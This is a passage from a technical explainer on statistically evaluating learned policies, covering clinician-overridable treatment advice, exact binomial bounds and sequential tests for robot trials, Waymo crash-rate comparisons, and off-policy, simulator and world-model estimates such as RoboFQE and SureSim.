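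The published trials include REINFORCE, cited by Kalimouttou and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication rather than to set drug doses. A poor message does much less harm than a poor insulin dose, so success in that trial would be little evidence that a dosing policy is safe.

### Advice that clinicians can override

Hospitals would probably introduce most of these policies as advice, with a clinician free to refuse it. The treatment patients receive then comes from what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. In its simplest form,

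$$\mu(a\mid s)=\alpha(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\big(1-\alpha(s)\big)\,c(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\alpha(s)$ is the probability that the clinician accepts its advice in situation $s$, and $c$ is what the clinician does after refusing it. An evaluation of $\pi$ from records assumes that $\alpha$ is always 1.

The value of the joint policy depends on which advice clinicians refuse. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of death under usual care. For half of them, following the advice lowers the risk to 14%, and for the other half it raises the risk to 22%:

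| What clinicians do | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 200 |
| Follow all advice | 180 |
| Refuse only the harmful advice | 170 |
| Refuse only the helpful advice | 210 |

In the last two rows, clinicians refuse exactly half of the advice, so the acceptance rate alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart. The last row is plausible because the most valuable advice may be the advice that differs most from normal practice, and clinicians have good reason to distrust such advice.

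Partial acceptance can also produce treatment that neither the policy nor the clinician would have chosen. The AI Clinician tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. A doctor who accepts the lower fluid dose but refuses the extra vasopressor may leave the patient with too little of both. Later recommendations then start from a condition the policy would rarely have produced, so estimates of the policy's value may no longer apply.

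Clinicians' ability to override the policy is an unreliable safeguard. Zhao warns that they can defer too readily to automated advice, or stop paying attention after too many alerts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), whose work with clinicians was based on the AI Clinician, treats it as an open question whether doctors using such a system do better than doctors alone.

Researchers cannot estimate $\alpha$ from old records, because those doctors made their decisions without seeing the advice, but they can design the system to make overrides easier to evaluate. Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing clinicians several reasonable treatments, each with a level of confidence, instead of a single answer. This leaves room for clinical judgement and raises the effective sample size, because more of the recorded decisions match a treatment the policy might recommend.

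Once the policy starts advising clinicians, the hospital should record what each clinician saw and when, and whether they accepted, changed, delayed or refused the advice. Their responses also affect how large a trial must be. If clinicians refuse half the advice at random, the five-point reduction in mortality becomes 2.5 points, and the trial needs about 12,000 patients instead of 2,900.

The trial should compare everyone assigned to advice, including patients whose doctors refused it, with everyone assigned to usual care. Including only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed, because doctors may refuse advice specifically when a patient looks very ill.

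## How many real robot trials are enough

When the new policy runs on real robots, the vial laboratory no longer needs importance weights, because the policy chooses its own actions. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, the laboratory can also replace the bounds for weighted returns with an exact bound calculated from the number of attempts and successes.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the policy succeeds with unknown probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent attempts. The probability of at least $k$ successes is

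$$\Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j},$$

which rises with $p$. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability equals $\delta$. With any lower success rate, a result as good as the observed one would happen less than $\delta$ of the time. The bound is above the true rate only if the robot has a lucky run, and such runs have a total probability of at most $\delta$.

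For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the sum reduces to $p^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided bound of 86.1% from the earlier example. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is $0.025^{1/20}$, or 83.2%. Both figures are correct, but a laboratory should choose one before the trials and report which it used. Two failures in the 20 attempts would lower the one-sided bound to 71.7%.

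For rare failures it is easier to work with the failure rate $q$. The probability of no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-q)^n$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}.$$

This is where the $3/n$ rule comes from. For 20 attempts, the rule gives 15% instead of the exact 13.9%, and for 300 attempts the two figures are nearly identical.

A plan that permits no failures needs the fewest attempts, but it often rejects good policies. Suppose the limit on broken glass is 1% and the policy's true rate is only 0.1%:

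| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that this policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts.

The same reasoning works for failures per hour. If failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so $T$ failure-free hours are evidence that the rate is below about $3/T$. Showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. That would take one robot 342 years or a thousand robots about four months, but a four-month trial cannot reveal a part that wears out after a year.

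### Driverless cars and human drivers

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the US were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

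By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million required if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo drove, so even a large difference in deaths would be hard to detect. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

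Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide stronger evidence. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%. The published rates imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is right.

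Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities where it had none. The $3/n$ rule shows how different the evidence is in each:

| City | Million miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, the data are compatible with a rate higher than that of human drivers.

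More miles narrow the confidence intervals. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The newer data include 15 such crashes against an expected 404, again a 96% reduction. If we treat the expected number as exact, the interval is now about 94% to 98%.

The human baseline is now a larger source of uncertainty than chance. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be 74%. Chance accounts for about three percentage points in either direction. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily put an uncertainty interval on the correction.

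An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, only 22% qualified, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

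This is a reduction of 68%, with a range of about 60% to 76% from chance variation in the count of 64. If the reviewers should have counted twice as many crashes, the reduction would be only 37%, so it would take a very large error in judgement to erase the advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, addresses this uncertainty by calculating its results under both stricter and looser assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded.

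Another objection, raised by critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles tested this by also comparing Waymo with new human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the new ones, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

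The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities is strong, but it doesn't extend to other places or other companies. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. The evidence also came after release, and Waymo bases its decisions about readiness on a separate safety case.

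### Comparing two policies

The laboratory may only want to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. This usually takes more trials than people expect, because chance affects both results. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of trials needed per policy is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

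The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, so the test wrongly finds a difference between two equally good policies at most 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 356 trials per policy. Halving the gap, with rates of 0.6 and 0.65, raises this to 1,471.

Most robot studies report only 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which also uses simulation to reduce the number of real trials needed. Even 50 trials per policy can reliably detect only a gap in success rates as large as 60% against 85%. If the true rates were 60% and 70%, an experiment of that size would miss the difference about four times in five.

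In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) ran a robot policy 100 times in each of two settings, one of which more often had distracting objects on the counter. The policy put a carrot on a plate in 59% of trials in that setting and 68% in the other. None of their tests could establish whether the distractions mattered. If those were the true success rates, a reliable answer would need a budget of about 500 trials per setting.

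### Why stopping early invalidates an ordinary test

Because trials are so expensive, a team will want to stop as soon as the result looks convincing, or add trials if it doesn't. Suppose the laboratory plans 299 attempts with no broken glass. One vial breaks, so the laboratory extends the test to 473 attempts, which allows one failure. If another breaks, it extends the test to 628. Each row of the earlier table is a valid test on its own, with a 5% error limit. But a policy that breaks exactly 1% of vials now has three chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing to 9.3%.

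Repeated testing also produces false positives when a team compares two policies. If the policies are equally good and the team applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points during the trials, it will declare a difference about 19% of the time. This happens because the results fluctuate randomly and the team stops only when a fluctuation looks significant.

A sequential test allows for these repeated checks from the start. Snyder and colleagues' version, called STEP, works as follows:

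1. The team sets an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50.
2. STEP divides the error limit evenly among the trials. In this case, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the permitted risk of a false result.
3. Before any robot moves, a computer works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each trial. It makes this set as large as possible while keeping the risk within the limit for equally good policies, whatever their shared success rate.
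4. The team runs both policies, compares the running totals with this list after each pair of trials, and stops when they match an entry. If it reaches the maximum without a match, the test gives no verdict.

In a towel-folding task, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained one in 92%. Applied to the recorded results, STEP needed only the first 19 trials of each policy to tell them apart. Raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 increased this to 23, so a team loses little by setting a generous maximum.

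STEP's reported saving of up to 32% is measured against other sequential tests, not against a plan with a fixed number of trials. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while the other two practical sequential methods needed 554 and 578. A fixed plan would have used 1,500.

STEP accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completes. It uses the same betting idea as the bounds described earlier. An evidence score starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it changes according to

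$$X_{n+1}=X_n\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' results, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the stake. As with those bounds, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the new policy is no better. With a stake of one half, the score passes 20 after eight consecutive pairs in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. N-SCORE adjusts the stake as results arrive, using only earlier trials.

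The researchers applied both methods to recorded trials from ten tasks, five real and five simulated. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies:

| | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The paper's headline reductions in trials, 70% compared with fixed plans and 50% compared with success-or-failure tests, come from the simulated tasks. On real robots, N-SCORE reduced trials by 43% and 24%, respectively. An older betting method did slightly better there, needing 260 trials, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from partial credit rather than from N-SCORE itself.

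Partial credit also changes what the trials measure, from whether a policy succeeds to how far it gets. In a real apple-cutting task, N-SCORE found a difference in average progress after 29 trials per policy, while 50 trials were not enough to show a difference in success rates. Knowing which policy usually gets further before failing helps a researcher choose what to develop next, but that policy may be no safer. A robot handling vials, for example, could earn credit for gripping the cap correctly and then break the glass.

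Early stopping tends to exaggerate the gap between policies, because the test stops when the observed gap is large. Also, 19 trials may show which policy is better but leave its failure rate very uncertain. A laboratory with an absolute safety threshold still needs either the number of trials that the binomial bound requires or a betting bound that stays valid under repeated checks.

### Confidence intervals and Bayesian posteriors

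A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a policy is good, which a confidence bound doesn't. The assumption it needs about success rates before the trials is called a prior. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1).$$

If a policy succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials, a uniform prior gives a 95% posterior probability that its success rate is above $0.05^{1/21}$, or 86.7%. This is close to the exact 95% lower confidence bound of 86.1%, but the Bayesian bound is reliable only if the prior is reasonable.

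The prior matters more when a laboratory uses it to reduce the number of trials. With a uniform prior, 298 attempts without a breakage give 95% probability that the breakage rate is below 1%. If the laboratory instead uses a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, because its earlier policies had about that breakage rate, it needs only 200 attempts without a breakage. The prior counts as 98 successful attempts that the new policy never made. This is reasonable for a small update to an old policy, but much less so for a new design that may fail in new ways.

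The Toyota Research Institute used uniform priors in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study of policies trained on many tasks at once. The team ran 1,800 real trials on two-armed robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. It plotted the whole posterior for each success rate instead of an interval, because a full curve contains more information than two endpoints and because readers often wrongly conclude from overlapping intervals that two policies are indistinguishable.

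Two policies' confidence intervals can overlap even when their success rates differ significantly. If one policy succeeds in 30 of 50 trials and another in 40 of 50, their exact 95% intervals run from 45% to 74% and from 66% to 90%, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. Plotting posterior curves doesn't solve this problem, because they overlap in the same way. The Toyota team therefore added separate tests, including a sequential test for success rates, and marked which policies differed significantly.

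In these tests, 50 trials were often too few to establish which policy was better. Across tasks, policies trained broadly and then on the specific task beat policies trained on that task alone, but the difference in success rate was significant on only two of five complex real tasks. The team warns that many robotics papers may be reporting noise because their samples are too small.

A sensible report for release would give the raw counts, the exact confidence bound and, if the laboratory has a defensible prior, the posterior. Readers who disagree with the prior can then apply their own to the counts.

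### Common faults in trial design

Besides independent trials and realistic conditions, all these methods need accurate scoring and a policy that stays the same.

**Shared setups and operators.** The towel-folding comparison used five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. That is enough to compare two policies on those arrangements, but it is weak evidence about new ones. If a policy succeeds in all 50 trials but the arrangement completely determines the result, there are only five independent successes, and the 95% lower bound is 55% instead of 94%. Operators and sessions cause a milder version of this problem. If 100 trials come from 10 sessions of equal size, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 27 independent trials. It is better to spread trials over many arrangements, days, operators and robots.

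The Toyota team's success rates don't predict performance in a real kitchen, because the team chose test conditions suited to comparing policies. It made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. When it changed the conditions, it avoided changes that would make most trials fail. For a safety claim, the laboratory should draw its test vials at random from those that actually arrive, including cracked and badly labelled ones.

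Unblinded scoring can bias a comparison between policies. An evaluator who hopes the new policy will win may position the vial more carefully for it, or count a trial as a success even though the vial was scratched. The Toyota team grouped its trials so that, within each group, every policy started from the same arrangement. The policies ran in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which one was running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot training methods, used the same design and notes that it also spreads the effects of gradual changes, such as wear and lighting, evenly across policies.

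Even careful scorers make mistakes. When other staff rechecked about 27% of the Toyota trials, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases. That disagreement rate hardly matters when comparing 60% with 85%, but it is more than twice the vial laboratory's 1% limit on breakage. The laboratory would need a more reliable measurement, such as a microscope inspection by someone who doesn't know which policy handled the vial.

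**Changes to the policy.** Suppose a vial breaks on attempt 150, the engineers retrain the policy, and the next 149 attempts succeed. The laboratory can't report one failure in 299, because the first 150 attempts tested a different policy. The 149 attempts with the retrained policy support a breakage rate below 2%, not 1%. The same caution applies to Waymo's 271 million miles, which span several years and presumably many versions of its software.

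Correcting an obvious mistake also creates a new policy. After finishing its trials, the Toyota team found that a coding error had incorrectly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected policy in a smaller simulated experiment. It performed about the same as the original in normal conditions and better in changed ones, but none of the 1,800 real trials had tested it.

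## Reducing real trials with logged data, simulators and learned world models

The vial laboratory needs 299 real attempts without a failure to support a claim that the breakage rate is below 1%, and it has to start again whenever it retrains the policy. Existing logs, a physics simulator, and a learned world model could replace some of those attempts. A learned world model is a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made given movements. Evidence from any of these sources can be wrong about the real robot, so the laboratory needs to know how large the errors are and whether a few real trials can correct them.

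### Why importance sampling seldom suits robots

Importance sampling needs the probability that the data-collecting policy gave to each logged action, and robot laboratories rarely record it. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE* that robot datasets often mix data from people controlling the arm remotely, scripted programs and earlier versions of a policy, so nobody can work out these probabilities afterwards.

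Many robot policies also make the same movement every time they face the same situation, so most weights are zero. If the new vial policy would turn a cap by exactly 31.4 degrees, logged turns of 31.3 and 31.5 degrees get zero weight, even though they help predict the result of a 31.4-degree turn.

Deng and colleagues recount that in 2019 Irpan and colleagues applied off-policy evaluation to robots that grasp objects using a camera. Importance sampling and learned models of the robot's surroundings both struggled with the images, so the researchers proposed off-policy classification, which checks how well a learned value function separates actions that can still lead to success from actions that can't. This method ranks policies but doesn't estimate their success rates.

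### How RoboFQE works

Fitted Q-evaluation can use near misses like the two cap turns, because its regression generalises between similar movements and doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. But researchers had mostly tested it on tasks described by a few numbers, such as joint angles, and it needs to know which logged attempts succeeded. RoboFQE, released in October 2026, adapts it to robots that work from camera images:

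1. A success detector labels each logged attempt 1 or 0. The detector is a vision-language model called LRM, which looks at the final image and the written instruction.
2. An image encoder called DINOv3 turns each camera image into a list of numbers describing its content. It learned to do this from unlabelled images before the robot data came in.
3. A network combines these numbers with the instruction and a movement, and learns to predict the return $Q$ if the new policy then takes over.
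4. After training, RoboFQE averages the predictions for the new policy's first movements over the starting images in the log.

For an attempt with success label $\hat r$, the regression target at step $t$ is

$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat r & \text{at the last step}\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(x_{t+1},a')\big] & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is what the policy receives at the next step and $a'$ is a movement the new policy would make there. The new policy has to propose movements for logged images, but it never has to carry them out.

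Deng and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each of its four suites has ten tasks, and the log for each suite held 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by half-trained policies. The researchers compared RoboFQE with three video world models. This table shows the error of the estimated return as a share of the true return, with the best of the three world models in the last column:

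| Suite | Time limit (steps) | RoboFQE | Best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 54.4% |

The return here is discounted by 1% per step, so it differs from the success rate. A success that comes 69 steps later counts half as much. On the longest tasks, the policy succeeded 43% of the time, but its true return was only 0.029. An evaluator could get this return wrong by misestimating either whether or when the robot succeeds.

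The true return also came from only 200 simulated runs. At a success rate of 43%, its standard error is around 8% of its value, larger than RoboFQE's reported error. The experiment is good evidence that RoboFQE beats the world models on long tasks, but it is too small to show that RoboFQE is accurate to within 6%.

RoboFQE produces a point estimate, not a confidence bound. The margins in the paper describe how its error varied in experiments where the true value was known, so they are not confidence bounds either. The laboratory could use such an estimate to choose which of its policies to test in real trials, but the estimate would not satisfy a safety test.

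### Where RoboFQE fails

When Deng and colleagues replaced the image encoder with one trained from scratch on the robot data, the error on the longest tasks rose to 32%. It rose to 31% when they removed the half-trained policies' attempts from the log, because demonstrations nearly always succeed and so contain little information about failure. Many robot laboratories keep only demonstrations, so they would have to collect some failures before using this method.

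The most worrying result for safety was on the Spatial tasks, where RoboFQE estimated the return of a policy that moved at random and never succeeded at roughly 0.18 to 0.25, about the same as for policies that worked. Nothing in the log resembled the random movements, so the network extrapolated. Deng and colleagues conclude that RoboFQE suits policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour, such as successive versions from one training run.

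RoboFQE was also tested on a real arm that stacked coloured blocks. The log held 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by another policy. Three new policies had true success rates of 33.0%, 58.5% and 81.0%, measured over 100 attempts per task. Returns were not discounted this time, so the return was the success rate. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5% ± 5.0% of the true rate, compared with 10.3% ± 10.2% for the best world model. Those ranges overlap heavily, so it's unclear which was more accurate.

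On the real arm, the success detector agreed with human judges only 83.3% of the time. Suppose it misjudges successes and failures at the same rate. A policy that succeeds 58.5% of the time would then appear to succeed 56% of the time, a small error, but one that succeeds 99% of the time would appear to succeed only 83% of the time. The detector is therefore useless for checking a 1% limit on failures.

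### Time limits and critical moments

Robot attempts often end because time runs out. If a laboratory stops every attempt after 30 seconds, a robot that dropped a cap and was picking it up again gets the same label as one that had jammed. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, explain that treating every time-out as a permanent failure makes value estimates too low, especially for policies that recover from their mistakes.

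Their method gives each moment a value $V$ between −1 (task completed) and 1 (success out of reach), using

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\min\{\ell(s),\,V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next moment. In the first stage, $\ell$ is −1 at success and 1 everywhere else, and the method learns only from successful attempts. A moment $k$ steps before success gets the value $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is −0.21 at 50 steps and 0.73 at 200. In the second stage, these values replace $\ell$ for all attempts. If a moment in a timed-out attempt looks like one from a successful attempt, it gets the better value, which then spreads back to the moments before it.

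Wang and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks and on cloth folding by a real, human-controlled arm. They measured how often each method recognised during a successful attempt that success was achievable. On cloth folding, the full method did so more than twice as often as the next best. However, it was slightly worse at recognising attempts that would time out, because a hopeless attempt can look promising. Mistaking a failing attempt for a promising one is more dangerous in a safety decision than failing to recognise a successful one.

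The logged attempts came from the policy under evaluation, so the method extracts more information from real trials already run but cannot replace the first ones. The vial laboratory may not need the method if it requires the robot to open a vial within 30 seconds, because a time-out then counts as a failure.

A simpler check is to compare the policy's proposed movements with an expert's on recorded demonstrations. The usual measure, mean squared error, weights every moment equally, even though deviations matter more when the robot is gripping a vial's cap than when it is carrying the vial across the bench. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the critical parts of each demonstration, such as contact, grasping and insertion, and measures the error only there. It also applies the smoothing that the robot would use in operation and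 ignores small differences in timing.

Across 27 versions of simulated policies, the new error measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the success rate (−1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. When the policies differed only in how much training data they had, the new measure's correlation was −0.70, while ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (0.90). On tasks absent from the training data, the correlations weakened to −0.69 for the new measure and −0.36 for ordinary error.

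Comparing a policy's movements with an expert's in logged data is a useful way to discard weak candidates with almost no effort. But the result is a distance between movements, and no formula converts that into a success rate. The comparison also doesn't test what the policy does after its own mistakes, because the next image in the log always follows from the expert's movement.

### What simulators and world models predict well

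A simulator can test how a policy handles the situations its own movements lead to, but building a faithful one takes a lot of work. SIMPLER (2024) matched the simulated arm's motion and the look of the scene to the real ones, and its rankings of policies agreed with rankings from real trials, according to Badithela and colleagues. The simulated rankings in *XPolicyLab* agreed only partly with real ones, so a laboratory can't assume that its own simulator will rank policies correctly.

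World models learn from video, which avoids the work of building a simulator. The policy receives generated images and outputs movements, the world model generates the next images, and a vision-language model classifies the attempt as a success or failure. Deng and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Robotics team built an evaluator of this kind on the video generator Veo and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials.

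World models tend to rank policies better than they predict absolute performance. On the real block-stacking tasks, the Cosmos model's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the true success rates but an average error of 24.5%. On the longest simulated tasks, its correlation was 0.56 and its error was 54.4%. Another model, WorldGym, had a negative correlation (−0.24) on those tasks, so it tended to rank worse policies higher.

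Errors accumulate because a world model generates video in short pieces, each based on the last. If a block drifts slightly out of place in one piece, the next piece starts from the wrong position. Deng and colleagues measured this on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark where the robot has to complete five tasks in a row. Ctrl-World, the best of the three world models here, has a memory meant to keep long videos consistent:

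| Share of runs completing at least | 1 task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82% | 76% |
| RoboFQE | 95% | 82% | 69% | 61% | 54% |
| Ctrl-World | 96% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Ctrl-World's estimate was exact for the first task but almost useless by the third. RoboFQE, which generates no video, degraded much less, though it still underestimated the final figure by 22 percentage points. Here the world model's errors made the policy look worse than it was, but such errors can also make a policy look better. A model trained mostly on successful attempts cannot generate a convincing failure, and without the half-trained policies' attempts in the training data, the world models' errors exceeded 100% on several suites. Video models also cannot test a policy that reads joint positions as well as images, because they generate only images.

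A policy can score very differently in two hand-built simulators. Using *ROBOGATE*, a testing tool made by Kim's company, Kim (2026) tested a policy that had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO attempts on 68 industrial scenarios built in a different simulator. It failed all 68. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering and contact physics, and notes that a scripted controller succeeded every time. But the objects, layouts and cameras also differed, and all seven learned policies in the study scored zero, even in ordinary conditions. A mistake in how the test passed images to the policies or converted their movement commands could produce the same pattern. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule this out, because it probably didn't use the camera. The result is a good reason to distrust a score from a single simulator, but it doesn't measure how much physics engines differ.

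### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A laboratory can use an inaccurate simulator safely if it measures the inaccuracy. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, does this for any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement, such as a computer's classification of galaxies that people could also classify by eye. For robots, the laboratory runs $n$ real trials and repeats each one in the simulator with the same object and starting position. It then runs $N$ further cases in the simulator alone. The estimate is

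$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{average real-minus-simulated gap}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the real result of paired trial $i$ and the $f$ terms are simulated results. If the simulator is too optimistic by ten points on average, the second term subtracts those ten points.

Suppose the vial laboratory runs 100 paired trials:

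| | Simulator succeeds | Simulator fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot succeeds | 80 | 0 |
| Real robot fails | 10 | 10 |

On the 100 paired vials, the robot succeeds 80% of the time in reality and 90% in simulation, a gap of −10 points. It succeeds in 92% of 2,000 further simulated cases, so its estimated real success rate is $0.92-0.10$, or 82%. This is higher than the observed 80% because the paired vials were slightly harder than usual in simulation.

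The benefit is a smaller margin. With the bell-curve approximation, the margin for a 95% lower bound is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sim}}}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}$ is the variance of the gap between paired results (0.09 here) and $\sigma^2_{\text{sim}}$ is the variance of the simulated results. This gives 5.0 points and a lower bound of 77%. The real trials alone have a variance of 0.16, a margin of 6.6 points and a lower bound of 73%. The 100 paired trials are worth about 170 unpaired ones.

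More simulation cannot shrink the margin much further. Even with unlimited simulated cases, the margin would still be 4.9 points, because only real trials can reduce the uncertainty about the gap.

### How many trials SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues built their method, SureSim, on this idea, but replaced the bell-curve approximation with exact betting bounds. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and added more than 2,100 simulated objects from existing collections. A real robot arm picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box, and a successful grasp earned partial credit.

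Pairing turned out to need care. The same starting position can lead to success once and failure the next time, and a single simulated run predicts such a result poorly. The researchers therefore ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions around each real one and averaged the scores. With 60 paired trials, they got these results:

| Policy and conditions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap | Real trials saved |
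|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| Trained on seven objects, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The first experiment should have saved nearly half of the trials, according to the formula based on the normal distribution. Exact bounds save fewer trials, partly because they must cover the full range of possible gaps.

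In the last row, dropping the hardest starting position raised the robot's average score to 98.3%. The simulator's average was 93.2%, which is fairly close, but it did not predict which of the few imperfect attempts would go wrong. Subtracting its results therefore added noise. In general, pairing helps only if the correlation satisfies

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_{\text{sim}}}{2\,\sigma_{\text{real}}},$$

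where the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the simulated and real scores. If real results vary very little, even a well-correlated simulator can fail this condition. That is bad news for safety tests, because a policy good enough for release should rarely fail. The vial laboratory can expect useful savings while its policy still succeeds 80% of the time, and probably much smaller ones when it is checking a 1% breakage limit.

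The guarantee also requires the paired cases and the extra simulated cases to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from other collections because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the second experiment, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones, so the correction lowers the estimate from the observed 0.825 to about 0.777. The difference between the simulated scores could be due to chance, but if the extra objects were harder, the corrected estimate applies to a mix of objects that the real robot will never encounter.

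### The same correction for logs and synthetic trajectories

SureSim needs real trials of the new policy. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, apply the correction when only the old policy has run. They train a generative model on half of the log, use it to produce synthetic trajectories under the new policy, and correct their average with the other half:

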